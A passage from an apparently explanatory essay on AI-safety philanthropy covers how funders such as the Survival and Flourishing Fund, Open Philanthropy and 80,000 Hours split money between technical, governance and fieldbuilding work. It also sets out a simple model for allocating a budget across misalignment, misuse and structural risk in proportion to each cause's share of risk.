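| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Mostly reducing existential risk from AI |

Technical and governance work don't correspond neatly to the three causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants to support legal liability and speed limits for AI as well as safety specifications and controls built into hardware. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86 per cent of the fund's 2025 grants under AI, but that label covers both technical and governance work. OpenAI's foundation names several areas where people could misuse AI, but much of the work in those areas would be technical.

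Fieldbuilding also makes it harder to infer a funder's beliefs about risk from its budget. A training programme may produce both alignment researchers and government advisers, so nobody can say in advance how much of the programme's budget is technical. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which compiles public grants up to June 2026, finds that fieldbuilding has received $326 million, about 43 per cent of all the money it itemises and more than any other category.

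In the same data, technical safety received $24.6 million and governance $18.4 million in 2023. Governance funding had grown about 46-fold from $0.4 million in 2018, but this does not show that funders' estimate of structural risk grew by as much. Large single grants also make yearly comparisons unreliable. The published series for governance leaves out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. That grant is larger than the governance totals for 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 combined.

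Career advisers have similar reasons for their choices. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argues that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and that there is a chance to influence it before laws and norms are settled. In its guide to technical governance, 80,000 Hours stresses that policy organisations have too few people with technical skills. A programmer might therefore do more good in policy even if most of the risk were misalignment, simply because fewer programmers apply. (Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so the two are not fully independent sources of advice.)

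AI companies publish less about what they spend on safety. One exception was OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give a new alignment team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years. The company disbanded the team the following May, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety, by Shah and colleagues, explains its priorities but gives no budget. It leaves out structural risks because they are hard for a developer to address, and it favours methods that engineers could apply quickly because powerful AI may arrive by 2030. These choices are sensible for one company, but if every organisation made them, the problems that no developer can solve would be left entirely to governments and philanthropists.

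### The case for following the shares anyway

A funder who rejects the shares still has to decide what to fund, and nobody has reliable figures for how much risk from misalignment, misuse or competition another $10 million would remove. Guesses about tractability may reflect which research is fashionable or which applicants the funder knows. Using the shares at least makes the funder consider the size of each problem, and under certain conditions they are exactly the right guide.

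Suppose that each doubling of effort on any cause removes the same fraction of that cause's original risk, and that the causes don't interact. If rᵢ is the original risk from cause i, eᵢ is the total effort on it and c is a constant, then

risk averted = c × rᵢ × log(eᵢ)

and one more dollar averts c × rᵢ / eᵢ. This is equal for every cause when effort is in proportion to risk, which is the advice in ISO 31000. A funder who has no idea which cause is more tractable could reasonably treat them all alike, and so start from this rule.

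The effort in the formula, though, is the whole field's, not one funder's. Suppose the shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent for misalignment, misuse and structural causes, and others already spend $80 million, $10 million and $10 million on them. The next dollar then averts eight times as much risk if spent on misuse as on misalignment. A small funder that divided its own money 40–40–20 would be applying the right split for the whole field without accounting for what others already spend.

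When causes interact, a funder should divide its budget by attributable fractions instead of assigned shares. In the example with 100 futures, these fractions are in the ratio 40 to 40 to 75, so about 26 per cent of the budget would go to misalignment, 26 to misuse and 48 to structural causes. Assigned shares by trigger would give structural causes only 20 per cent. The split by attributable fractions is still approximate, because reducing one cause changes how much the others matter.

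Shares are most useful when they differ enormously. The attributable fraction limits how much risk any effort against a cause can remove, so even a perfect remedy for a cause that accounts for a thousandth of the risk would avert no more than that thousandth. A forecaster who attributes 95 per cent of the risk to misalignment and 1 per cent to misuse, with no overlap, should fund work on misuse only if a dollar removes at least 95 times as large a proportion of misuse risk as it would of misalignment risk. A difference that large is possible, but the forecaster would need strong evidence for it.

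Expert estimates are usually much closer together. Among the five most likely catastrophes in the Delphi study, the largest average probability was 1.3 times the smallest. If a dollar reduced the smallest risk by twice the percentage it reduced the largest, the smallest would be the better one to work on. Twofold differences in cost and tractability seem very common, and a funder can often learn about them by asking applicants what they would do with the money and who else has offered to fund them.
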